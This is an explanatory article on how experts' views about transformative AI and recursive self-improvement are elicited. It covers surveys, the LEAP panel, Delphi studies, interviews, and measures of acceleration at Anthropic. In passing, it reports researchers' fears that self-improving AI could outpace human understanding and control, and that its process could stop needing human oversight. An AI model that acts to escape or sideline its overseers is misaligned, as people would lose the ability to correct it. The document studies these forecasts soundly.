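# Expert elicitation and disagreement about transformative AI and recursive self-improvement

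## What experts disagree about and how their views are collected

Expert elicitation is any planned procedure for collecting expert judgements, with or without probabilities. Researchers use it when a decision cannot wait for data. Over the past two decades they have applied it to transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the disagreement they record is about the prospect of AI systems doing the research that improves AI systems. Some experts expect an explosion of capability to follow, while others expect a plateau or progress at roughly the pace of recent years.

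### From Good's argument to AI that runs experiments

The idea of recursive self-improvement is much older than the technology. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. His better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep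 it under control".

Good's argument starts from a machine that already outperforms people at everything. He did not estimate how much better each generation of machines would be or how long each would take to build. Until such a machine existed, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers working closely together, which is roughly how AI companies work now.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. In practice, a company trains a model, and its researchers use the model to write code, prepare training data and run experiments. If that makes the work faster or better, the next model arrives sooner or is more capable, and the researchers give it more of the work. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up with each round, so years of progress happen in months or less.

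Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the early part of this loop at the company. Until 2023, staff wrote their own code. Then they began pasting in short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could edit whole files. By 2026, the agents ran code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents. In May 2026, Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase.

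AI agents also ran a research project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

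Recursive self-improvement has already begun under the looser definition above, but not under Anthropic's, which requires a system to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. People who argue about this may therefore be having a verbal dispute, which would disappear if they used the term in the same sense. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that substantial disagreement remains among people who share definitions, training, employers and data.

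### Automation, acceleration and discontinuity

Forecasts about self-improving AI often treat three questions as one: whether AI systems will take over AI research, whether progress will then accelerate, and whether the change will come as a sudden jump. The older debate about a technological "singularity" also mixed several ideas. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) separated the term into acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, because careful accounts of the singularity combined all three.

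AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do work that improves AI systems, from partial help to full automation. It can differ a good deal from acceleration, which is about how fast results arrive. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and reports that human review of the code has become a new bottleneck.

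METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and measured the pace of results rather than the amount of code. It estimated that scores on a composite index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Progress had therefore roughly doubled in speed while code output had grown eightfold, though the baselines differ somewhat. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. The 1.9 estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

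Experts combine the answers in different ways. Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" view, on which AI could fully automate AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. People who hold this view think superintelligence might still take a decade or more, because algorithmic progress yields diminishing returns or because hardware, data and theoretical insight hold it back. Advocates of a gradual takeoff expect AI to speed up research slightly at first, then modestly, then dramatically, so that outsiders can watch it happen. Advocates of a rapid takeoff expect recursive self-improvement to compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory and before the wider economy shows any sign of it.

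### Measuring a discontinuity

A discontinuity is a jump far above the earlier trend, as distinct from progress that is fast but continuous. AI Impacts, a research group, measures the jump in years. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, the calculation for a steady trend amounts to this:

size of jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years elapsed

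AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in technological progress by how many years ahead of the previous trend it is. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If a new device now reaches 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. It took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts classes a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and a longer one as large. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive. Neither chess programs between 1984 and 2018 nor AlexNet, the 2012 system that transformed image recognition, showed a jump of more than ten years on the measures the group checked.

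The arithmetic is easy, but the result depends on what the earlier trend is taken to be. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* leaves that to the researcher's judgement of fit, with a preference for straight lines and exponentials. The choice can change the result a lot. For example, the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the earlier trend in ship size if that trend was exponential, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if it was a steeper, hyperbolic curve.

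METR's finding is not a discontinuity on this measure, because a year at 1.9 times the old pace puts a company only 0.9 years ahead of trend, and the company got there by steady gains. But a ten-year threshold, which suits ships and bridges, may be too coarse for AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate a three-year jump would be a thousandfold gain but would still fall below AI Impacts' lowest category.

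AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends and found jumps of at least ten years' progress in 20 of them, but it had picked trends that looked likely to contain them, so the share is an upper bound. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that the historical record implies a relatively low base rate for AI, but that a sufficiently new technical approach could bring different subproblems and a different rate of progress. The sceptical paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) notes that growth in the number of transistors on a chip shows no break around the time that engineers began to design chips with software. This is fair evidence about partial automation but weaker evidence about full automation, since people still did much of the design work.

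### The methods

In a survey, researchers ask many people the same fixed questions. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) traces surveys on this subject back to 1972. The paper's own survey asked conference attendees how many years it would take for various milestones to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely, which let each respondent express uncertainty as well as a best guess. Surveys mostly don't record respondents' reasons, and the wording of a question can greatly affect the answers. In a 2016 survey that the paper discusses, the median forecast was 45 years for high-level machine intelligence and 120 years for AI that outperforms people at all jobs, although the surveyors had meant the two questions to be logically equivalent.

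A panel is a group of people who answer questions repeatedly over months or years. It can show whether individuals have changed their minds, which separate surveys of different people cannot. It still produces mainly numbers unless the organisers also collect written explanations. The people who stay to the end may also differ from those who drop out.

In an interview, an expert can reject the question, draw a distinction or explain their reasoning. Epoch AI, a research group, interviewed eight AI researchers partly to see where and why their predictions about automation differed. Eight interviews are too few to show how common a view is, and the interviewer decides which themes to report.

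A Delphi study surveys anonymous experts in several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier for them to back down and makes them less likely to defer to a famous name. If the answers converge, the final round alone does not show whether the experts were persuaded or just moved towards the middle.

Experts at a workshop can question each other's terms on the spot. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held over a day and a half in July 2025. Company staff can speak more freely in private, but readers get the organisers' summary and usually cannot tell who held which view or how firmly.

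An adversarial collaboration is a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view on the main issue. The method lets experts explain what would change their minds, but it involves few participants, and organisers have usually chosen them because their views are far from the middle of the range.

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. One expert might think full automation of AI research is 80% likely by some date, and an intelligence explosion 10% likely if that happens. Another might put automation at 10% and an explosion at 80% if it happens. If both think an explosion is impossible without automation, they give it the same overall chance, 8%. Asking for the conditional forecast shows that they disagree sharply about how likely automation is to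 lead to an explosion. However, experts may imagine the condition coming about in different ways, and nobody can score the forecast unless the condition comes true.

Organisers can combine these methods. In a workshop for IAPS's *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, eleven participants investigated and discussed whether a project led by the US government would build the first AI system of a specified advanced kind, assuming the system first appeared in the United States by 2035. They then estimated the probability.

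Careful elicitation doesn't help if experts misjudge their own experience. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced software developers were 19% slower with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) later reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to assess risk and concluded that it provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing and partly because calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

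### What an average leaves out

Suppose five experts put the chance that automated AI research would set off an intelligence explosion at 5%, and five others put it at 90%. The mean is 47.5%, which none of them believes, and it would be the same if all ten had said 47.5%. The median is no better, because it is also 47.5% and would jump to 5% or 90% if an eleventh expert joined one of the camps.

Publishing the whole spread of answers would reveal the two camps, but not why they differ. The five low answers might all rest on a shortage of computing chips, or on five unrelated doubts, and the evidence worth gathering would be different in each case. (Whether pooling makes sense at all depends on the kind of disagreement.)

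Real groups split this way too. In a 2025 panel cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave AI a chance of 81% or more of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether the two groups disagreed about how able AI would become or about how hard the problems are. In the IAPS workshop, the average was 34% overall and 28% among the six professional forecasters. If the overall figure is a simple mean, the five policy experts must have averaged about 41%, so the overall figure falls between the averages of two groups with different training.

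Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to look for the models of technological change behind the forecasts instead of averaging them. The term for such a model here is a paradigm: an expert's linked assumptions about how AI research works, which shape how that expert reads new evidence. (AI researchers also use the word for a technical approach such as deep learning, which is a different sense.)

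Disagreements over estimates are simpler. Two experts may agree that computing power limits AI research but disagree over whether the supply will double in one year or two. Because they accept the same measurement, one of them will revise their estimate when the figures come in.

Experts who disagree about whether progress depends on new paradigms can also interpret the same measurement differently. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Someone who accepts this can read METR's figure of 1.9 as an early cycle of recursive self-improvement, while someone who thinks progress depends on rare ideas can read it as a one-off gain from automating the easy part. METR had access to confidential evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much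 of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Toner and colleagues concluded from their workshop that new data may not resolve these disagreements, because different views come with different assumptions about how AI research works.

It helps to ask experts for their predictions in advance. An expert who thinks there is a loop should expect next year's multiple to be well above 1.9, while one who thinks the gain was a one-off should expect it to fall back towards 1. If the multiple stays near 1.9, both can probably explain the result.

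## Large surveys and a standing panel of forecasters

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the results of the survey, the largest of AI researchers up to then. At the time, Anthropic's staff were only starting to paste in code from chatbots, so the forecasts are now mostly of historical interest. There seems to be no newer round. In early 2026, the AI Impacts blog listed a reanalysis of the 2023 answers and a methodology FAQ, but no new survey results.

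### Two dates for nearly the same event

Grace and colleagues asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average forecast reached a 50% chance for high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but not until 2116 for full automation of labor.

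AI Impacts has found a gap of more than sixty years between the two dates each time it has asked, including in the 2016 survey. This is puzzling because an occupation presumably consists of tasks, so the dates should be close.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

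Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. The order of the questions may have mattered. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last automated, so they had a hard case in mind. Also, only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

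Some respondents may also think that a job is more than its tasks, because someone has to decide what to do next and answer for the result. This belief would matter for AI research too, since a system could do each step of a project well and still be unable to run the project. Respondents did not have to give reasons, so the survey cannot separate the effect of this belief from the effect of question wording. Two people who cite 2047 and 2116 may seem to disagree by 69 years, even though both dates come from the same survey.

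The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents were given certain years and estimated the probability that a milestone would be reached by then. The other half were given probabilities and estimated the years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the 50% point was 34 years away with the first form and 17 years away with the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two. But even the longer estimate was shorter than the 2022 survey's combined figure of 37 years, so the survey is better evidence that expected timelines shortened than for any particular date.

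Respondents in 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but an earlier date for AI researchers.

### Asking about an intelligence explosion

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress would speed up, including progress in AI itself, and this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median answer was "even chance", a category that covered 41% to 60%.

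The word "could" makes the answers hard to interpret, since someone may accept that the loop could do this and still think it unlikely. Rejections of the argument are also ambiguous, because a researcher might have doubted that progress would accelerate at all, or only that it would accelerate tenfold within five years.

Two other questions asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence had arrived. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster after two years, and an 80% chance after thirty years. For AI vastly better than humans at every profession, the medians were 10% after two years and 60% after thirty. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave it a substantial probability. The figures fit a gradual takeoff better than a rapid one or a permanent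 bottleneck, although medians from separate questions may not match any one respondent's views.

Only the last of these medians changed between 2016 and 2023, rising from 50% to 60%, while the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 14 years earlier. Researchers in 2023 expected powerful AI sooner but held much the same views about what would follow. Perhaps they had learned little about that from recent progress, though broad answer categories can hide small shifts in opinion.

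### Objections to the framing

The survey's critics objected mostly to its questions about human extinction. Half the respondents had put the probability of extinction at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the critics' complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. Some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist one day, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction or what the hypothetical systems could do.

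Dietterich's objection also applies to the questions about progress after high-level machine intelligence, but I would be wrong to treat it as decisive.

 

People can say what they would expect if something happened without believing that it will. But readers easily forget the condition, and an answer means little if the respondent cannot imagine the situation. Van Erven's complaint is weaker when applied to the explosion argument, which at least includes a mechanism.

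Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the survey invitation. She noted that AI Impacts had left out conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior people and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from the effective altruism movement, which has long campaigned on existential risk. Katja Grace, the lead researcher, replied that at least one survey should establish whether AI researchers share that concern, and that she had written about the arguments against it.

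Of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted, 15% took the survey. The team paid participants and revealed little about the topic beforehand, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have dominated the sample, but most of the forecasts came from people who had not thought extensively about the question.

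### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute surveys the same people about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first three waves, which covered general AI progress, science, and adoption.

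In those waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Each wave has five or six questions, with background figures and rules for deciding the outcome. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and good written explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

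The accuracy prizes depend on a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of the respondents. Staff of top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of the respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, and their main results hardly changed. But weighting cannot show whether the laboratory staff who joined think like those who declined.

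Experts' professions explain little of their disagreement about AI. Economists disagree among themselves, as do computer scientists. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, reports that only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

Forecasts can vary because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree with each other. To measure both, Murphy and colleagues asked for three numbers on many questions. An expert's middle number is one that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The expert also gives a low number, with a 25% chance that the outcome will be below it, and a high number, with a 25% chance that it will be above. The researchers fitted a curve to each expert's numbers, pooled the curves and split the variance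 of the result:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' mean forecasts

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the share of AI research tasks that AI will do in 2030. Ana's mean forecast is 30% and Ben's is 50%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the average variance of their individual forecasts is 100. Their mean forecasts are each 10 points from the midpoint of 40, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is 200, half from uncertainty and half from disagreement. If Ben's mean forecast were 70%, disagreement would contribute 400 out of 500, or 80%.

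Across LEAP's questions of this type, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 51%. So much of the spread would remain even if the experts all agreed on their mean forecasts. In the example, agreement on 40% would halve the variance but reduce the standard deviation only from about 14 points to 10.

The split varies by question. Uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance in forecasts of how many US work hours would involve generative AI in 2030, but 41% for the share of new drug sales in 2030 from AI-discovered drugs. The split also depends on the fitted curves, especially at the extremes. If experts give ranges that are too narrow, as forecasters often do, the method understates how uncertain they ought to be.

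### What the written reasons add

The variance split shows how much experts disagree but not why. LEAP collects written rationales to find the reasons. These totaled 1.7 million words over the first three waves, including more than 600,000 from experts and superforecasters.

The rationales in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) suggest that experts disagreed about both AI's abilities and the difficulty of the Millennium Prize problems. Experts with high forecasts pointed to AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and expected similar progress to continue. Those with low forecasts thought such contests were a poor guide, because the prize problems need new concepts and can take up whole careers. Many also thought that current language models could not do that kind of work without a new architecture.

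Experts could also give very different probabilities while agreeing about what AI would achieve by 2030. Those with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help as "substantially assist", while those with low forecasts used a stricter standard. Many experts with low forecasts also noted that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award.

Experts drew opposite conclusions about the general pace of progress from the same few years. One wrote that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another found recent progress "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems. They seem to be interpreting the evidence through different paradigms, but a few sentences from each expert are not enough to establish that.

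Nobody asks the panelists follow-up questions, so the rationales do not show which reason would change a forecast if it proved wrong. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* urged the institute to look harder for such cruxes. A team member replied that cruxes and numerical forecasts are closely related. The commenter agreed, but suspected that experts often don't recognise their own insights as cruxes, and suggested giving them more room to write freely.

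### AI research and revised timelines

The Forecasting Research Institute ran Wave 4 in November and December 2025 to collect forecasts about how AI-driven research might lead to an explosion of capability. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* summarises the results. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

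The median expert also expected the value per employee of top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030. The median expert gave a 50% chance that, by the end of 2032, at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion or more, and expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030.

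These measure the mechanism only indirectly. A high coding score shows that AI could do more of the work, but not that research would speed up as a result. A company's value per employee might rise because AI replaces staff or because investors are too optimistic, and panelists gave both explanations in their rationales.

In Wave 8, held in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave about how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more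 than one, but these larger changes mostly cancelled out in the average.

The institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a strong professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists would agree that such a system existed. The median forecast for when they would agree, assuming they did so before 2100, was 2050.

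The institute's heading gives the year 2050 but omits the condition. Multiplying the two medians puts the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%. The experts gave a 75% conditional chance by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because medians do not strictly multiply, but they make the panel look more cautious than the heading does. The late 2050s is also later than the 2047 date from AI Impacts, even though that survey's definition included physical tasks.

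### A vote share reported as a probability

In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one in 2030 as the best match. The average expert's forecast was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as the chances that the world would most closely match each scenario. The institute can score the forecasts against a panel vote in 2030, whereas no official statistic could show which scenario was the best match.

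A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that a predicted vote share is not a probability. Suppose Clara is sure that exactly 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario in 2030. David thinks there is a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that every panelist will choose it, and that otherwise nobody will. Both might answer 23%, but only David thinks a majority could choose the rapid scenario.

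The objection is correct. The two quantities match only if the panelists will all agree in 2030, and they already disagree about how to interpret the past few years. The institute accepted the objection and revised both the report and the post, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction matters because the original figure looked like a direct estimate of the chance of very fast progress, which the survey did not collect.

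The commenter had also complained that the institute left out the words "best match". Panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes still had to put their expectations under "slow". The first version of the report described that scenario as a plateau near current levels, although the scenario included AI that could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. The panel's superforecasters come from Good Judgment, which has made a similar complaint about a later wave. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the institute's blog summary lacked the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment has an interest here, since the institute asked panelists in that wave when AI would beat the company's forecasters.

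### Capability or its effects

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used conditional forecasts to separate disagreement about AI's future capabilities from disagreement about their economic effects. They surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Participants gave a probability for each of three scenarios, much like LEAP's, and then forecast the US economy under each one.

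Suppose two economists both expect annual growth of 4% in the rapid scenario and 2% otherwise. If one gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance and the other 60%, their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 3.2%. These forecasts differ only because the economists disagree about how capable AI will become. If both instead give the rapid scenario a 40% chance and still expect 2% growth otherwise, but one expects 3% growth in the rapid scenario and the other 7%, their forecasts are 2.4% and 4.0%. Here they disagree only about how much those capabilities would affect growth.

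Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they disagreed about AI's effects. They contrast this with the view that the main dispute is over the pace of AI progress. As in LEAP, disagreement within each group was larger than the differences between groups.

The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 at 61.4%. Yet most economists' overall forecasts stayed close to past trends, because they expected slow adoption, demographic pressures and shortages of infrastructure. Even in the rapid scenario, they forecast annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, with the share of adults in the labour force falling from 62% to 55%. Those would be large changes, though the United States grew at a similar rate after the Second World War.

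The rapid scenario includes autonomous researchers that can do years of research in months or days. Some economic models of such a world produce far faster growth. Karger and colleagues cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. The economists in the survey either doubted that automated research would have such effects or thought that other constraints would limit growth. Some may not have fully imagined the scenario.

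If the finding is right, better measurements of AI capability would do little to reduce disagreement among these forecasters. But the finding does not settle the dispute about recursive self-improvement. The scenarios fix what AI can do by 2030, and the questions are about growth and jobs, so a forecaster could expect an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories and still expect the economy to respond slowly.

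### The forecasts against events

Soon after Wave 4 closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a set of hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems, more than double the median expert's forecast for 2026 and equal to the forecast for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader commenting on its post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them and no more than one each. Because each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, the size of the miss is uncertain, but the forecast was still too low.

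Wave 8 had a similar result before it closed. Panelists forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. At an 80% success rate, the best horizon was 1.5 hours when the wave opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May 2026, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

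The mathematics forecast was further off. In 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls it a milestone in the history of mathematics and notes that it came from mathematicians and AI models working together. The researchers surveyed in 2023 were even further off, expecting AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem.

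The Brier score for the panel's median depends on the date. A 60% forecast for 2040 scores 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. A 10% forecast for 2027 scores 0.81. However, if the question depends on the award of the prize, the two-year wait rules out 2027, and the 10% forecast will score well.

The rationales help to show which experts were right for good reasons. Many with high forecasts had cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a team of mathematicians were within "a year or year and a half" of solving a prize problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes. These experts were right about the problem and nearly right about the date, but wrong about the company. The result counts heavily against the experts who thought that current AI could not contribute to such work, but not against those who gave low numbers only because of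 the prize rules.

A single miss proves little, because an event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten. But the panel has consistently underestimated AI capabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters in a 2022 tournament also underestimated AI on three benchmarks. These errors are not independent, because one mistaken belief about the pace of progress could cause them all. However, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, though they underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue.

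It would be reasonable to adjust LEAP's capability forecasts towards faster progress. We have much less reason to adjust the panel's views on the consequences of those capabilities, because benchmark scores and proofs don't test those views. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate on questions like the coding benchmark and see what else they believe. That could show whether good forecasters of capability are more likely to expect an explosion, but it wouldn't show whether that expectation is correct.

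## Interviews with researchers about automating AI research

Interviewers can ask the follow-up questions that LEAP leaves out. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, looks back on interviews with 25 researchers from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and universities such as Princeton and Stanford. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and the full study came out in March 2026. Two smaller studies from 2024 and one from 2019–20 cover some of the same topics, so readers can see which disagreements have lasted.

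### Who took part and what they heard

The team invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, or 14%, about the same rate as in AI Impacts' survey. It looked for a range of views, including contrarian ones, rather than sampling at random, and ended each interview by asking who else might see things differently. Nine participants were academics, seven worked at frontier laboratories (the companies building the most capable models), four had left such laboratories, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

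The interviewer had 14 core questions, starting with open ones about how AI would speed up AI research and what that would look like. The interviewer then asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which, within a year, AI goes from doing research tasks under human direction to improving itself faster than people can follow. Participants who did not know the scenario heard a summary.

The interviewer had prepared a definition of an intelligence explosion, in which AI would quickly develop more advanced AI, which would do the same faster and better, until capabilities grew beyond human comprehension and the process no longer needed people. Someone could easily expect the acceleration without the rest, so the interviewer also asked whether participants were sceptical of parts of the idea. This let them judge the parts separately, but it also encouraged them to look for something to doubt.

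After a prediction, the interviewer often asked what evidence would change the participant's mind. That is a direct request for a crux.

### The same path and the same worry

Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first helps with coding, then takes over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. Field says the last stage begins when removing human oversight improves the results. Anthropic's account of its move from chatbots to coding agents fits the early part of this path.

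Participants agreed, but only loosely. The *AI 2027* summary describes a similar path and may have influenced some answers, although the open questions came first. The stages also overlap. One participant illustrated the first stage with a tool that would make their coding five times as fast, and the second with a tool that would make them three to five times as fast. CSET's workshop that July had discussed four models of automation.

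Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify other dangers. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

But 16 participants also expressed scepticism about explosive growth. In a group of 25, at least 11 people must have done both (20 + 16 − 25), so the figure of 20 does not measure how many expected an explosion. People can worry about an outcome they think is unlikely, or about research that merely goes several times faster. Field says the dispute is over the word "recursive", because participants accepted that AI can improve AI development but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound into a runaway process, and how soon. The essay goes too far in concluding that they do not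 disagree about whether recursive improvement is possible, since two of the 25 clearly dismissed it.

One company researcher said that self-improvement is already happening gradually, although people talk as if it will start suddenly one day.

### Ideas and execution

Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Many described the missing ability as creativity or research taste. Two thought the hard part was validation, because AI can already produce plenty of ideas but someone has to pick the good ones.

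A PhD student said that picking good research ideas might stay hard because most ideas are mediocre, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the few that are extremely valuable. The student added that models tend to learn what is typical of their training data. Field adds that there is no answer key for this skill, since nobody knows in advance which hypotheses will prove fruitful.

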